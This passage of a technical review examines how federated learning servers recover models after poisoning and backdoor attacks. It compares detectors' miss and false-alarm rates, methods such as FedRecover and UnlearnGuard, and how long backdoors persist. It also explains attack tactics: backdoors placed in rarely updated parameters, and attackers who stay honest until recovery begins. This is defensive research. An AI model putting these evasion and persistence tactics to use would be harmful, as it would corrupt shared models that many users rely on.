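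Poisoning may be hard to undo for two reasons. One explanation is that poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to reverse the change. The other is that poisoned examples move the model in directions that clean data hardly affect, so training on clean data can't move it back. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations. The second would explain why further training by honest clients so often leaves a backdoor in place, and it is a reason to prefer repairs that use what the attackers sent, such as subtraction and FAUN.

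All eight methods started from the poisoned model, as federated repair methods do, so the findings apply less directly to FedEraser and FedRecover, which go back to the initial model. A federated server is also at a disadvantage in that it never sees the poisoned examples that the eight methods received.

Other results are more encouraging. In the *MUBox* tests, a method that pushes many weights to zero gave the best balance between removing the poison and preserving accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapted one of the eight methods for poisoned data, which removed the poison more effectively and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the federated method FAUN removed backdoors nearly as well as retraining.

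In some of these tests, though, the backdoor may have been easy to remove. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports that models forgot backdoored data quickly when the remaining clients continued training, while the influence of ordinary data could persist. But in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, backdoors survived further training. These results suggest that persistence depends heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor. In Jin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, further training alone came within half a percentage point of retraining, so almost any method that included it would have looked effective.

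### Testing with unfamiliar attacks

A theorem could settle the question if it directly bounded the attack success rate for non-convex models and any trigger. Meeting the probabilistic definition of certified unlearning would come close, but this is difficult with a large neural network unless the server restricts training as severely as FATS does.

Independent audits are more practical for now. Researchers would settle on a method and its settings before a separate team chose attacks that the method's designers had not used, such as a backdoor planted in a single round or a trigger that occurs naturally in photographs. Each test would compare the method with retraining and with further training alone, to show whether the method itself removed the backdoor.

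Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise test could also work in a federated system. An auditor could run one client with noisy images, ask the server to remove that client, and check the recovered model for traces of the noise. This would reveal leftover influence without introducing anything harmful, but it couldn't show how a real attack would behave.

Audits would also need more repetitions than most papers report. In Jin and colleagues' MNIST tests, a method called Ferrari had an average attack success rate of 32.7% over three runs, with a standard error of 22.4 percentage points.

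## What happens when some attackers are missed

FedRecover's theorem and most of the experiments so far assume that the detector found every attacker. Zhao and colleagues, for example, removed all the malicious clients before testing FAUN and competing methods. Real detectors miss some attackers, who then take part in the recovery, and flag some honest clients, whose data then no longer contribute to the model. Cao and colleagues call the share of malicious clients missed the false negative rate, and the share of honest clients flagged the false positive rate.

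Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the detector misses a quarter of them and flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Remaining | 5 | 76 | 81 |

The attackers' share of the clients falls from 20% to about 6%, but the five that remain can still send poisoned updates whenever the server requests new ones. The model also loses four of the 80 honest clients, which hardly matters if the other 76 hold similar data. But detectors flag unusual updates, so the honest clients removed are likely to be the ones with unusual data, which may be the hardest to replace.

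### How often detectors err

The example's assumptions about honest clients are optimistic. Dou and colleagues tested seven existing detectors when 30% of the clients were malicious. The table shows the results for three of them on CIFAR-10. FLAME groups similar models and flags the outliers, while FLTrust compares each client's model with one that the server trains on a small clean dataset.

| Detector | No attack: honest flagged | Trim attack: attackers missed / honest flagged | Two backdoor attacks at once: attackers missed / honest flagged |
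|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 9% / 28% | 0% / 16% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 2% / 5% | 34% / 30% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 16% / 15% | 29% / 22% |

The published table lists FLAME as missing 28% of attackers and flagging 9% of honest clients. Those rates would mean it classified 85% of clients correctly, but the overall accuracy printed beside them is 78%. Swapping the rates, so that FLAME missed 9% of attackers and flagged 28% of honest clients, gives the published 78%.

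*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* reports a similar problem with an older detector, Spectral, which flags every client whose reconstruction error is above average. Spectral's false positive rate averaged 23% when clients had similar data and 25% when they didn't.

With FLDetector's error rates from the last column, the detector in the example would miss 7 of the 20 attackers and flag 24 honest clients. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged clients would be honest, and attackers would make up 11% of the remaining clients. But Dou and colleagues averaged the rates over single rounds and ignored a flagged client only in the round when it was flagged. A server that waited for repeated flags before removing a client would probably lose fewer honest ones.

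### FedRecover with an imperfect list

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST after a Trim attack, raising each of the detector's error rates from 0 to 0.5. The missed attackers attacked again whenever the server requested an exact update from them. FedRecover's test error stayed almost identical to that of retraining, except with FedAvg once the detector missed about 40% of the attackers. The savings in client work were stable throughout.

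Retraining had to use the same imperfect list of suspected attackers, so matching the retrained model's performance doesn't show that the recovered model was clean. The attackers' share was also small, since missing half of the 20 leaves 10 among 90 clients. At the highest false positive rate, the 40 remaining honest clients had about 24,000 images in total, which is plenty for MNIST.

In another test, the missed attackers amplified their backdoor updates to make up for the attackers the server had removed. FedRecover's test error rose slightly, and the attack success rate stayed low. This test used the trimmed mean, which is well suited to blocking a few amplified updates, so FedAvg would have been a harder test.

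Romandini and colleagues tested what happens when their pruning method, FedUP, removes an honest client that was wrongly flagged. They removed one honest client from groups in which 4 of 10 or 9 of 20 clients were malicious. Test accuracy fell by at most two percentage points and settled within two to five rounds. The model remained more accurate on the removed client's data than on the test set, so it had kept some of what it learned from that client. The attackers apparently stayed in the group, but the researchers don't report the attack success rate in this test.

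These results suggest that a server should flag doubtful clients when many others hold similar data. They provide little evidence about whether to flag a hospital that holds most of the examples of a rare disease.

### Missed attackers also have a history

Cao and colleagues attribute FedRecover's resilience to the small number of rounds in which clients send exact updates. With their default settings, five missed attackers could send 1,110 poisoned updates, compared with 10,000 during retraining.

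But the server estimates the other 8,890 updates itself from the attackers' stored updates. If an attacker poisoned the original training, its stored updates are poisoned too. In the first estimated rounds, the recovered model is still close to the original one, so the estimates will be close to the poisoned updates and the server will repeat part of the attack even if the attacker does nothing.

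Missed attackers can also weaken the check for abnormally large estimates. The threshold depends on the remaining clients' stored updates, and in the example, 6% of those updates come from attackers. If the attackers amplified their updates, those values would set the threshold for every remaining client, and the server would accept much larger errors in its estimates of honest updates.

FedEraser has a related weakness because it reuses the stored lengths of clients' updates. If a missed attacker amplified its updates during training, FedEraser will amplify that attacker's new updates as well.

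Repair methods that compare flagged clients with the rest seem less sensitive to a few errors. In the example, FedUP's "malicious" average would include four honest models, and its "honest" average would include five malicious ones. If the missed attackers resembled the ones the detector caught, and the flagged honest clients resembled other honest clients, every difference between the averages would shrink by 27%, so FedUP would still rank the weights in the same order. However, the missed attackers could restore the backdoor during the training that follows.

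### Attackers that target the recovery

An attacker can also behave honestly throughout training and attack only during recovery, so a detector that examines training updates has no malicious updates to find. Wang and colleagues, who developed UnlearnGuard, showed that such attackers can keep the recovered model poisoned.

The experiment used MNIST and 100 clients. The server removed 20 attackers after training and ran the recovery with the other 80, of which 16 were also malicious. Those 16 tried to keep the recovered model close to the poisoned one, rather than just raise its error. The table shows test error rates when the original attack was a Trim attack. The last three rows show results for more elaborate aggregation rules. Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours, Bulyan combines that kind of selection with trimming, and FLAME also serves as a detector.

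| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no attack during recovery | FedRecover, attacked | UnlearnGuard (distance), attacked | UnlearnGuard (direction), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |
| Bulyan | 13% | – | 19% | 12% | 13% |
| Krum | 10% | – | 16% | 11% | 12% |
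| FLAME | 6% | – | 21% | 9% | 8% |

With FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean, FedRecover's model was about as bad as the one it was meant to replace. Under FedAvg, a backdoor attack had a success rate of 98% after recovery, compared with 99% before. Even when the attackers knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule, FedRecover's error after the Trim attack was 22% to 38%.

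This conflicts less with Cao and colleagues' results than it may seem to. When the 16 attackers used an ordinary Trim attack during recovery, FedRecover's error rose by at most four percentage points, which agrees with the earlier finding. Wang and colleagues' attackers did more damage because they targeted the recovery itself. They also made up a larger share of the clients, 20% compared with at most 11%. In a separate test that varied this share, FedRecover's error was 12% with 5% of clients malicious and 89% with half malicious. A few missed attackers, as in the example at the start of this section, may therefore do little harm.

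The attack that affected FedRecover also left FATS with an error of 25%. Wang and colleagues don't report how retraining from scratch would have fared, which is an important omission. Retraining would give the attackers 2,000 rounds to act in, but every honest update would be exact, so it could be more or less vulnerable than FedRecover.

### UnlearnGuard

With UnlearnGuard, all remaining clients send exact updates in the first five rounds. After that, the server estimates updates as in FedRecover, compares each estimate with the client's recent stored updates, and requests an exact update only if the estimate isn't consistent with them.

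In the distance version, the server finds the largest distance between any two recent stored updates. It accepts the estimate if the estimate is within that distance of every recent update. In the one-parameter example, client A's stored updates were −8, −10 and −12. The largest distance is 4, so the server would accept only estimates between −12 and −8.

The server would reject the correct estimate for A in round 3, which was −0.5, but accept a wrong estimate of −10. The stored updates come from the poisoned run, and after a strong attack an honest client's correct update may be very different from them. After rejecting the correct estimate, the server would ask A for an exact update, which would give A some work but wouldn't harm the model.

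The direction version is meant to accept an estimate that points the same way as the client's past updates. The server then rescales the estimate to the median length of those updates, so an inflated estimate can't move the model too far.

The printed formula instead accepts an estimate if its highest cosine similarity with the stored updates is no greater than the highest similarity among the stored updates themselves. An estimate that points in the opposite direction would pass. The formula also allows the server to compare a stored update with itself, which gives a similarity of 1, so every estimate would pass. If the code works this way, clients send nothing after the fifth round, and attackers have almost no opportunity to interfere. But FedRecover's error on MNIST was 37% without periodic correction, so rescaling would have to prevent most of that error. Wang and colleagues don't report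 how many exact updates either version requested, a number that would help explain the results.

Both versions performed well in the tests. After a backdoor attack in training and the targeted attack in recovery, the attack success rate was at most 1%. Wang and colleagues also tested them against an attacker that knew the filtering rule. Errors were 5% to 8% for the direction version and 6% to 16% for the distance version, close to their usual levels. All of these tests used MNIST, and the accompanying theorem assumes that the server has caught every attacker.

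UnlearnGuard probably works best against attackers that were honest during training, because their stored updates are honest too. It checks the server's estimates against those records, not the exact updates that clients send. If a missed attacker poisoned the original training, an estimate that repeats its poisoned updates will closely match its history. Wang and colleagues removed all the clients that attacked during training, so they didn't test this case.

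### Provoking one recovery after another

Attackers can also stall training by letting themselves be caught one at a time, so that the server keeps stopping to repair the model.

FedUP's rate limit is meant to prevent this by leaving about ten rounds between recoveries and handling new detections in batches. FedUP recovered within four rounds in its own attack tests, which would leave at least six of every ten rounds for normal training.

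The same gap would not help a server that retrains from scratch, because retraining took up to 75 rounds in those tests. The gap has to be longer than the recovery, but a longer gap keeps the poisoned model in use for longer.

Batching is also a problem for FedUP, which compares models from a single round. If the server excludes a flagged client immediately, it won't have a current model from that client when recovery starts several rounds later. It could keep the client's last model and accept a less precise comparison, or leave a known attacker in training until recovery starts. Romandini and colleagues argue that the rate limit prevents this kind of attack, but they don't test this claim.

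The limit restricts how often the server recovers, but not the total number of recoveries attackers can cause. Twenty attackers can cause at most 20 recoveries, but an attacker who can easily register fake clients could keep causing them indefinitely. Checking who is allowed to join would address this problem more directly than the limit does.

Malicious removal requests can also damage a model, as *FedMUA* (2025) and *BadFU* demonstrate, so a client's request should receive some scrutiny before a recovery starts.

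### Whether a robust aggregation rule is enough

The median or trimmed mean might handle the attackers that the detector misses, because these rules work best against a few attackers and detection has already removed most of them.

The worked example partly supports this. If the server sorts the 76 honest clients' values for one parameter, their median lies between the 38th and 39th. If all five missed attackers send very high values, the median of all 81 values is the 41st honest value, two and a half places higher. Before detection, 20 attackers among 100 clients could have moved the median by ten places.

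But a shift of two or three places can be large if the honest clients' data differ, and attackers can push in the same direction every round. Wang and colleagues' results show that this protection can fail when a fifth of the clients in the recovery are malicious. The attack on FedRecover did serious damage under all five robust rules in their table. Under UnlearnGuard, plain FedAvg matched or beat all five, tying with the trimmed mean in the direction version.

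In the FLAME row, the poisoned model had an error of only 6%, because FLAME had already blocked most of the original attack. FedRecover's recovery, which was also attacked, raised the error to 21%, and even UnlearnGuard's models were slightly worse than the one they replaced. After an untargeted attack that did little damage, the server might do better to exclude the flagged clients and continue with the current model. It can't safely do that if it suspects a backdoor.

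The backdoor tests can't show whether robust rules protect the recovery. With the median and trimmed mean, the original backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time, so the later attackers had almost nothing to preserve. A better test would plant the backdoor under FedAvg and then recover with the median. The server could switch rules this way because FedRecover estimates each client's update separately, but both teams kept the same rule throughout.

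### Testing detection and recovery together

Most experiments choose the detector's errors by hand or assume there are none. A real detector would tend to miss the attackers that best imitate honest clients and to flag the honest clients with the most unusual data. Removing randomly chosen clients can't reproduce either effect.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines detection and recovery in one loop. The server divides training into windows of ten rounds. It predicts each client's update from earlier ones and averages the prediction errors over the window. If the clients fall into two clear groups, it removes the group with the larger errors and rebuilds the window with a version of FedRecover.

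The models Shaaban and colleagues recovered were 88% to 93% accurate on MNIST and 77% to 86% accurate on Fashion-MNIST when 5% to 45% of clients were malicious. In their reported timings, recovery on MNIST was 1.2 to 3.8 times faster than retraining, although they state in the abstract that it reduces computation by at least 20 times. They don't report how many attackers the detector missed or how many honest clients it flagged in these runs, so their results don't show how either error affected recovery.

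A test could settle this question by passing a real detector's list directly to several recovery methods and reporting both of the detector's error rates alongside the final accuracy and attack success rate. It would include attackers that know the whole procedure, including some that stay honest until recovery begins. The test should compare each method with retraining that includes the same missed attackers. Comparing the results with a model retrained without any attackers would show how much damage the detector's mistakes caused.

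The server should also be able to run its detector again during recovery, since an attacker that was inactive in training has to give some evidence of itself when it attacks. FedRecover might make this harder because, for most of the recovery, clients send exact updates only every tenth round. A detector that needs several suspicious updates in a row could therefore take dozens of rounds to flag a client.

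## What late detection costs

Detection delay is the number of rounds between an attacker's first malicious update and the detector flagging that attacker. A longer delay means that people may be using the poisoned model for longer, and that the server has more training to undo or repeat afterwards.

The harm to users from late detection depends on when the model goes into service. If a group of hospitals releases its model only after training ends, a 1,000-round delay in detection during training harms no patients. But if a phone keyboard receives every new version of its model, its users are exposed to the attack from the first bad round. They remain exposed during recovery unless the operator withdraws the model, in which case they have to wait for a new one.

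Backdoors probably take the longest to detect, because an untargeted attack lowers accuracy and somebody usually notices. In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client planted a backdoor that worked nearly 100% of the time throughout 2,000 rounds under two robust aggregation rules, and for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. In most tests, ordinary accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point.

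### How long the poison lasts

The simplest response to late detection is to remove the malicious clients and keep training. This requires no stored history or special algorithm, but it works only if further training with the honest clients gradually removes the effects of the poisoning.

In the one-parameter example, it does. Client C left the model at −6, while training without C would have reached 8.75, a difference of 14.75. Clients A and B halve that difference in every further round, so after five rounds it is below 0.5. In general, a round of honest training changes the difference δ between the poisoned and clean models to roughly

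(1 − ηH) · δ

where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the honest clients' loss. In the example, η is 0.5 and H is 1. If H were 0.001, about 64% of the difference would remain after 900 rounds, and if H were 0, all of it would remain forever. Honest training therefore repairs only the damage that affects the honest clients' own loss.

*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) derived a version of this formula for networks and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, measuring how strongly the honest clients' gradients responded to the attackers' change. For an attack in round 5, the value was 3.56 and the effect soon faded. For nine later attacks, between rounds 11 and 93, the value was at most 0.07, and the formula predicts lasting damage when the value is that low. The effect of an attack on a partly trained model may therefore be harder to wear away than that of an attack at the very start.

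In experiments by Sun and colleagues, attackers made up half of the participants in each attacked round and tried to make the model misclassify particular images. With one target image, the effect lasted more than ten further rounds, whether updates were combined using the median or a trimmed mean that discarded 80% of them. With ten target images, it faded after five to nine rounds in all but one setting, where it took more than ten. Sun and colleagues explain that targeting ten images requires changing the model in more directions in parameter space, so honest training is more likely to disturb some of those changes.

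The effect lasted longer when clients held different data. The earlier finding that uneven data help a model forget a backdoor concerned attackers with unrepresentative data. Here the attackers' images came from the same distribution as everyone else's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Earlier backdoors often disappeared once the attackers stopped sending updates. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) puts the backdoor in the parameters that change least during training, which roughly doubled how long backdoors lasted across ten image and language tasks.

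Backdoors from newer attacks last much longer. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the attackers after 400 rounds and continued with honest clients only. The backdoor's success rate stayed high for over 1,000 rounds, while Neurotoxin's declined gradually. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Over 900 rounds later, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Training stopped at round 3,000, so the backdoor may have lasted longer.

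The results from 2026 are more mixed. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agencies training a model to spot crimes in surveillance video. One agency taught the model to classify crimes filmed in low light as normal. After the attack stopped, its success rate fell below 50% within 20 rounds in every setting. It took between 53 and 250 rounds to settle below 25%, and in two settings it never settled below 20%.

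It is unclear how much of that remainder is a backdoor. A clean model would also miss some crimes in the dark, and the published tables don't include a clean model's rate. According to the abstract, the backdoor stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after occasional attacks under FedAvg, but a table lists 120 rounds for it to settle below the same threshold. The 336 figure counts every round above 25%, including later spikes, so the 120 figure must allow for some fluctuation.

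Researchers who design attacks want them to look durable, just as those who design recovery methods want them to look effective. Because published settings differ widely, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a shared test suite in *BackFed*. They found that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data for poisoning and testing. They also found a coding error in A3FL, an attack that lasted about as long as the new attack in *SPA*. Fixing the error made A3FL much less effective. Durability also depended heavily on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset.

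### When continued training is enough

After an untargeted attack, continuing training without the attackers is a reasonable first step. The damage raises the honest clients' loss, so their updates counteract it, and the server can measure the recovery on ordinary test data.

After a backdoor attack, it is a gamble. Many early backdoors faded once the attack stopped, but most of those in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests survived continued training, and the durable attacks of 2025 lasted for hundreds of rounds. The server can't tell which kind it has, because it doesn't know the trigger. Waiting longer doesn't solve this. If 900 more rounds leave the backdoor intact, the clients have done nearly as much work as a 1,000-round retraining would have taken, and the model is still unsafe. (Those rounds aren't entirely wasted if the operator had planned to keep training anyway.)

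Sun and colleagues propose making continued training more effective by having honest clients add random noise to the parameters whose gradients barely change from one step to the next, where long-lasting damage can remain. In tests with one target image, this removed the attack's effect in one round when clients had similar data and within five when they didn't, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. The server doesn't need to know who the attackers are, but every client has to change how it trains. The tests covered attacks on chosen images, not attacks that use triggers, and an attacker who designs a backdoor to last might also design it to withstand the noise.

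### Rolling back to a clean model

If the server knows which round the attack began in, it can restore the global model saved just before that round and retrain without the attackers. This requires only the saved global models, and 2,000 of them take up about 2 GB for the small ResNet-20 network. The result differs slightly from retraining from scratch because the restored model includes the flagged clients' earlier honest contributions, but that should do no harm.

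The server usually doesn't know which round was the first malicious one, because the first suspicious update may come long after it, especially if the attacker started with small changes. Going back too far is safer than not going back far enough. If the server goes back 100 rounds too far, it loses 100 rounds of training, but stopping 100 rounds short can leave a working backdoor in the starting model.

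One safe choice is to roll back to the round in which a flagged client first took part, which the server can look up. This works well if the attackers registered fake clients late in training, but it amounts to retraining from scratch if those clients were there from the start.

Crab uses the flagged clients' influence on the stored rounds to estimate where recovery should start. In Jiang and colleagues' 40-round experiments, it never started later than round 7, so it kept at most 18% of the original training. Loosening its threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 barely lowered accuracy, but loosening it to 0.9 clearly did, so there seems to be some room for error in choosing a starting point, at least in a short run.

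This probably does not carry over to an attack that starts late. Crab compares running totals, so a long clean period lets attackers exert more influence later before they exceed the limit. Suppose the server stores every round and the other clients contribute an influence of 10 in each. The flagged clients contribute 1 per round for the first 200 rounds, while they behave honestly, and 5 per round after that, when they attack. With the threshold at 0.3, the limit at round 400 is 0.3 × 4,000 = 1,200. The flagged clients' total is 200 + 5 × 200, also 1,200. Crab would accept the model from round 400, after 200 rounds of attack. Comparing influence over only recent rounds would avoid this.

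### How the cost grows with delay

In this hypothetical example, attackers start in round 200, and the detector flags them in round 1,000 or round 1,800. The table shows the calculated number of rounds of work each remaining client has to do to bring a recovered model to the same point in training.

| Method | Detection at round 1,000 | Detection at round 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 1,000 | 1,800 |
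| Rollback to round 200, then ordinary training | 800 | 1,600 |
| FedRecover from the initial model | 122 | 202 |
| FedRecover from round 200 | 102 | 182 |
| Direct repair with FAUN | 50, if it still works | 50, if it still works |

If detection comes 800 rounds later, clients have to do 800 more rounds of work when the server retrains or rolls back, but only 80 more with FedRecover's default settings. With FedRecover, the server also has to store and process 800 more rounds of updates. Knowing when the attack began saves clients 200 rounds of work with retraining or rollback, and 20 with FedRecover.

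There is some evidence that FedRecover can cope with long delays in detection. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, attackers sent malicious updates in all 2,000 rounds, and the recovered models were about as accurate as retrained ones. But the models were small, and FedRecover's estimates of client updates may get worse as the original run moves further from the clean one.

FAUN's figure is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues report results only for 200 rounds of training. FAUN also assumes that the attackers' last ten updates represent the rest, which is harder to believe after 1,600 rounds of attack. The remaining clients might also need more than 50 rounds to restore what the repair damages.

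The rows also can't be compared directly, because a round involves more work in some papers than in others. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a client processed 32 images per round. In Zhao and colleagues', it made five passes over 3,000 images, or 15,000 in total. At those rates, a client would process 750,000 images in FAUN's 50 rounds and 57,600 in 1,800 rounds of retraining.

The same caution applies to how long a backdoor lasts. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, each round uses 10 of 100 clients, so 300 rounds of cleaning give every client about 30 turns. Their Reddit set-up uses 100 of 83,293 clients per round, so at least 64% of clients won't have taken part after 300 rounds.

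### Recovery in windows

A server can also limit how much it has to recover by checking for attackers regularly and repairing the model before continuing. Shaaban and colleagues propose a scheme in which the server checks every ten rounds and, if it flags any clients, rebuilds only those ten rounds with FedRecover's formula.

The remaining clients compute exact updates in the first two rounds of the ten-round window, in every third round and in the last two. Allowing for overlap, that makes six exact rounds, and the server estimates the other four. Clients save 40% of the work of repeating the window, compared with almost 90% when FedRecover rebuilds a long run, but the server only has to rebuild ten rounds. If the server detects an attack in the window where the attack began, the repair takes six rounds of client work whether training is at round 1,000 or round 1,800.

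The reported times support this explanation of the savings. With 15% of clients malicious, recovery on MNIST took 0.81 to 0.83 minutes, compared with 3.05 to 3.17 minutes for retraining. The runs went to round 40, so retraining took nearly 0.8 minutes for every ten rounds, about as long as recovery took to repair one ten-round window. Estimating updates apparently saved no time in the simulation, and nearly all of the gain came from redoing ten rounds instead of 40.

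With 35% malicious, the times depended on when the attack began:

| Attack began in round | Recovery | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 min | 3.10 min |
| 10 | 2.47 min | 3.08 min |
| 20 | 1.64 min | 3.16 min |
| 30 | 0.84 min | 3.20 min |

These times are close to three, three, two and one times as long as repairing a single window takes. An attack that began in round 10, 20 or 30 left exactly that many windows, so the server may have had to repair every one, which would happen if the first check missed some attackers and they kept attacking. Window-by-window recovery takes little time only when detection is quick and nearly complete.

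If an attacker passes the check, the server accepts a poisoned window and continues training from it. Shorter windows leave less to repair but give the detector less evidence. If the server saved the global model at the end of each window, it could go back further when a slower detector later finds an attacker. With 10-round windows, that would mean 180 saved models after 1,800 rounds.

### Faster detection or cheaper recovery

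A detector can act sooner if it accepts weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Whether earlier detection is worth the extra false alarms depends partly on what the server does after an alarm.

A false alarm at round 1,000 requires 1,000 rounds of work from each remaining client if the server retrains, and 122 if it uses FedRecover. Catching a real attack 100 rounds earlier saves each client about 100 rounds of work with retraining, or 10 with FedRecover. One false alarm therefore adds at least as much work as detecting ten attacks 100 rounds sooner would save. The server also loses the data of the honest clients it removed. Faster detection is hard to justify by the reduction in recovery work alone, so the case for it has to rest on the harm that the poisoned model would do in use.

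The harm from late detection varies widely. A hundred more rounds of slightly odd keyboard suggestions may not matter much, while a car that misreads road surfaces could cause an accident on any day of the delay. With window-by-window recovery, a false alarm requires only six rounds of client work, so a server can use a much more sensitive detector.

The operator can also reduce exposure without starting a recovery. If the evidence is weak, it could put an older version of the model back into service, which requires no work from clients, and wait for stronger evidence before removing anyone or starting a recovery. The older version might also be poisoned, but this is less likely the older it is. A model that is a few hundred rounds out of date will often be only slightly less accurate.

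### Experiments that vary the delay

Most recovery experiments use a single detection delay, so they don't measure how quickly each method gets worse as the delay grows. Shaaban and colleagues varied when the attack started, but only within 40 rounds. A better test would start the same attack in round 200 and run recovery after delays of 10, 100, 800 and 1,600 rounds. It would compare continued training, rollback, FedRecover and direct repair with retraining, and count the examples each client processes as well as the rounds.

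The test should include a backdoor designed to last and attackers who stop long before the detector flags them. Rollback should run twice, once from the true last clean round and once from the server's estimate of it, to show how much worse recovery is when the server doesn't know the true round. A second set of runs could use a real detector at several levels of sensitivity and record its false alarms. Operators could then weigh the extra recoveries against the number of times people used the poisoned model before the alarm.
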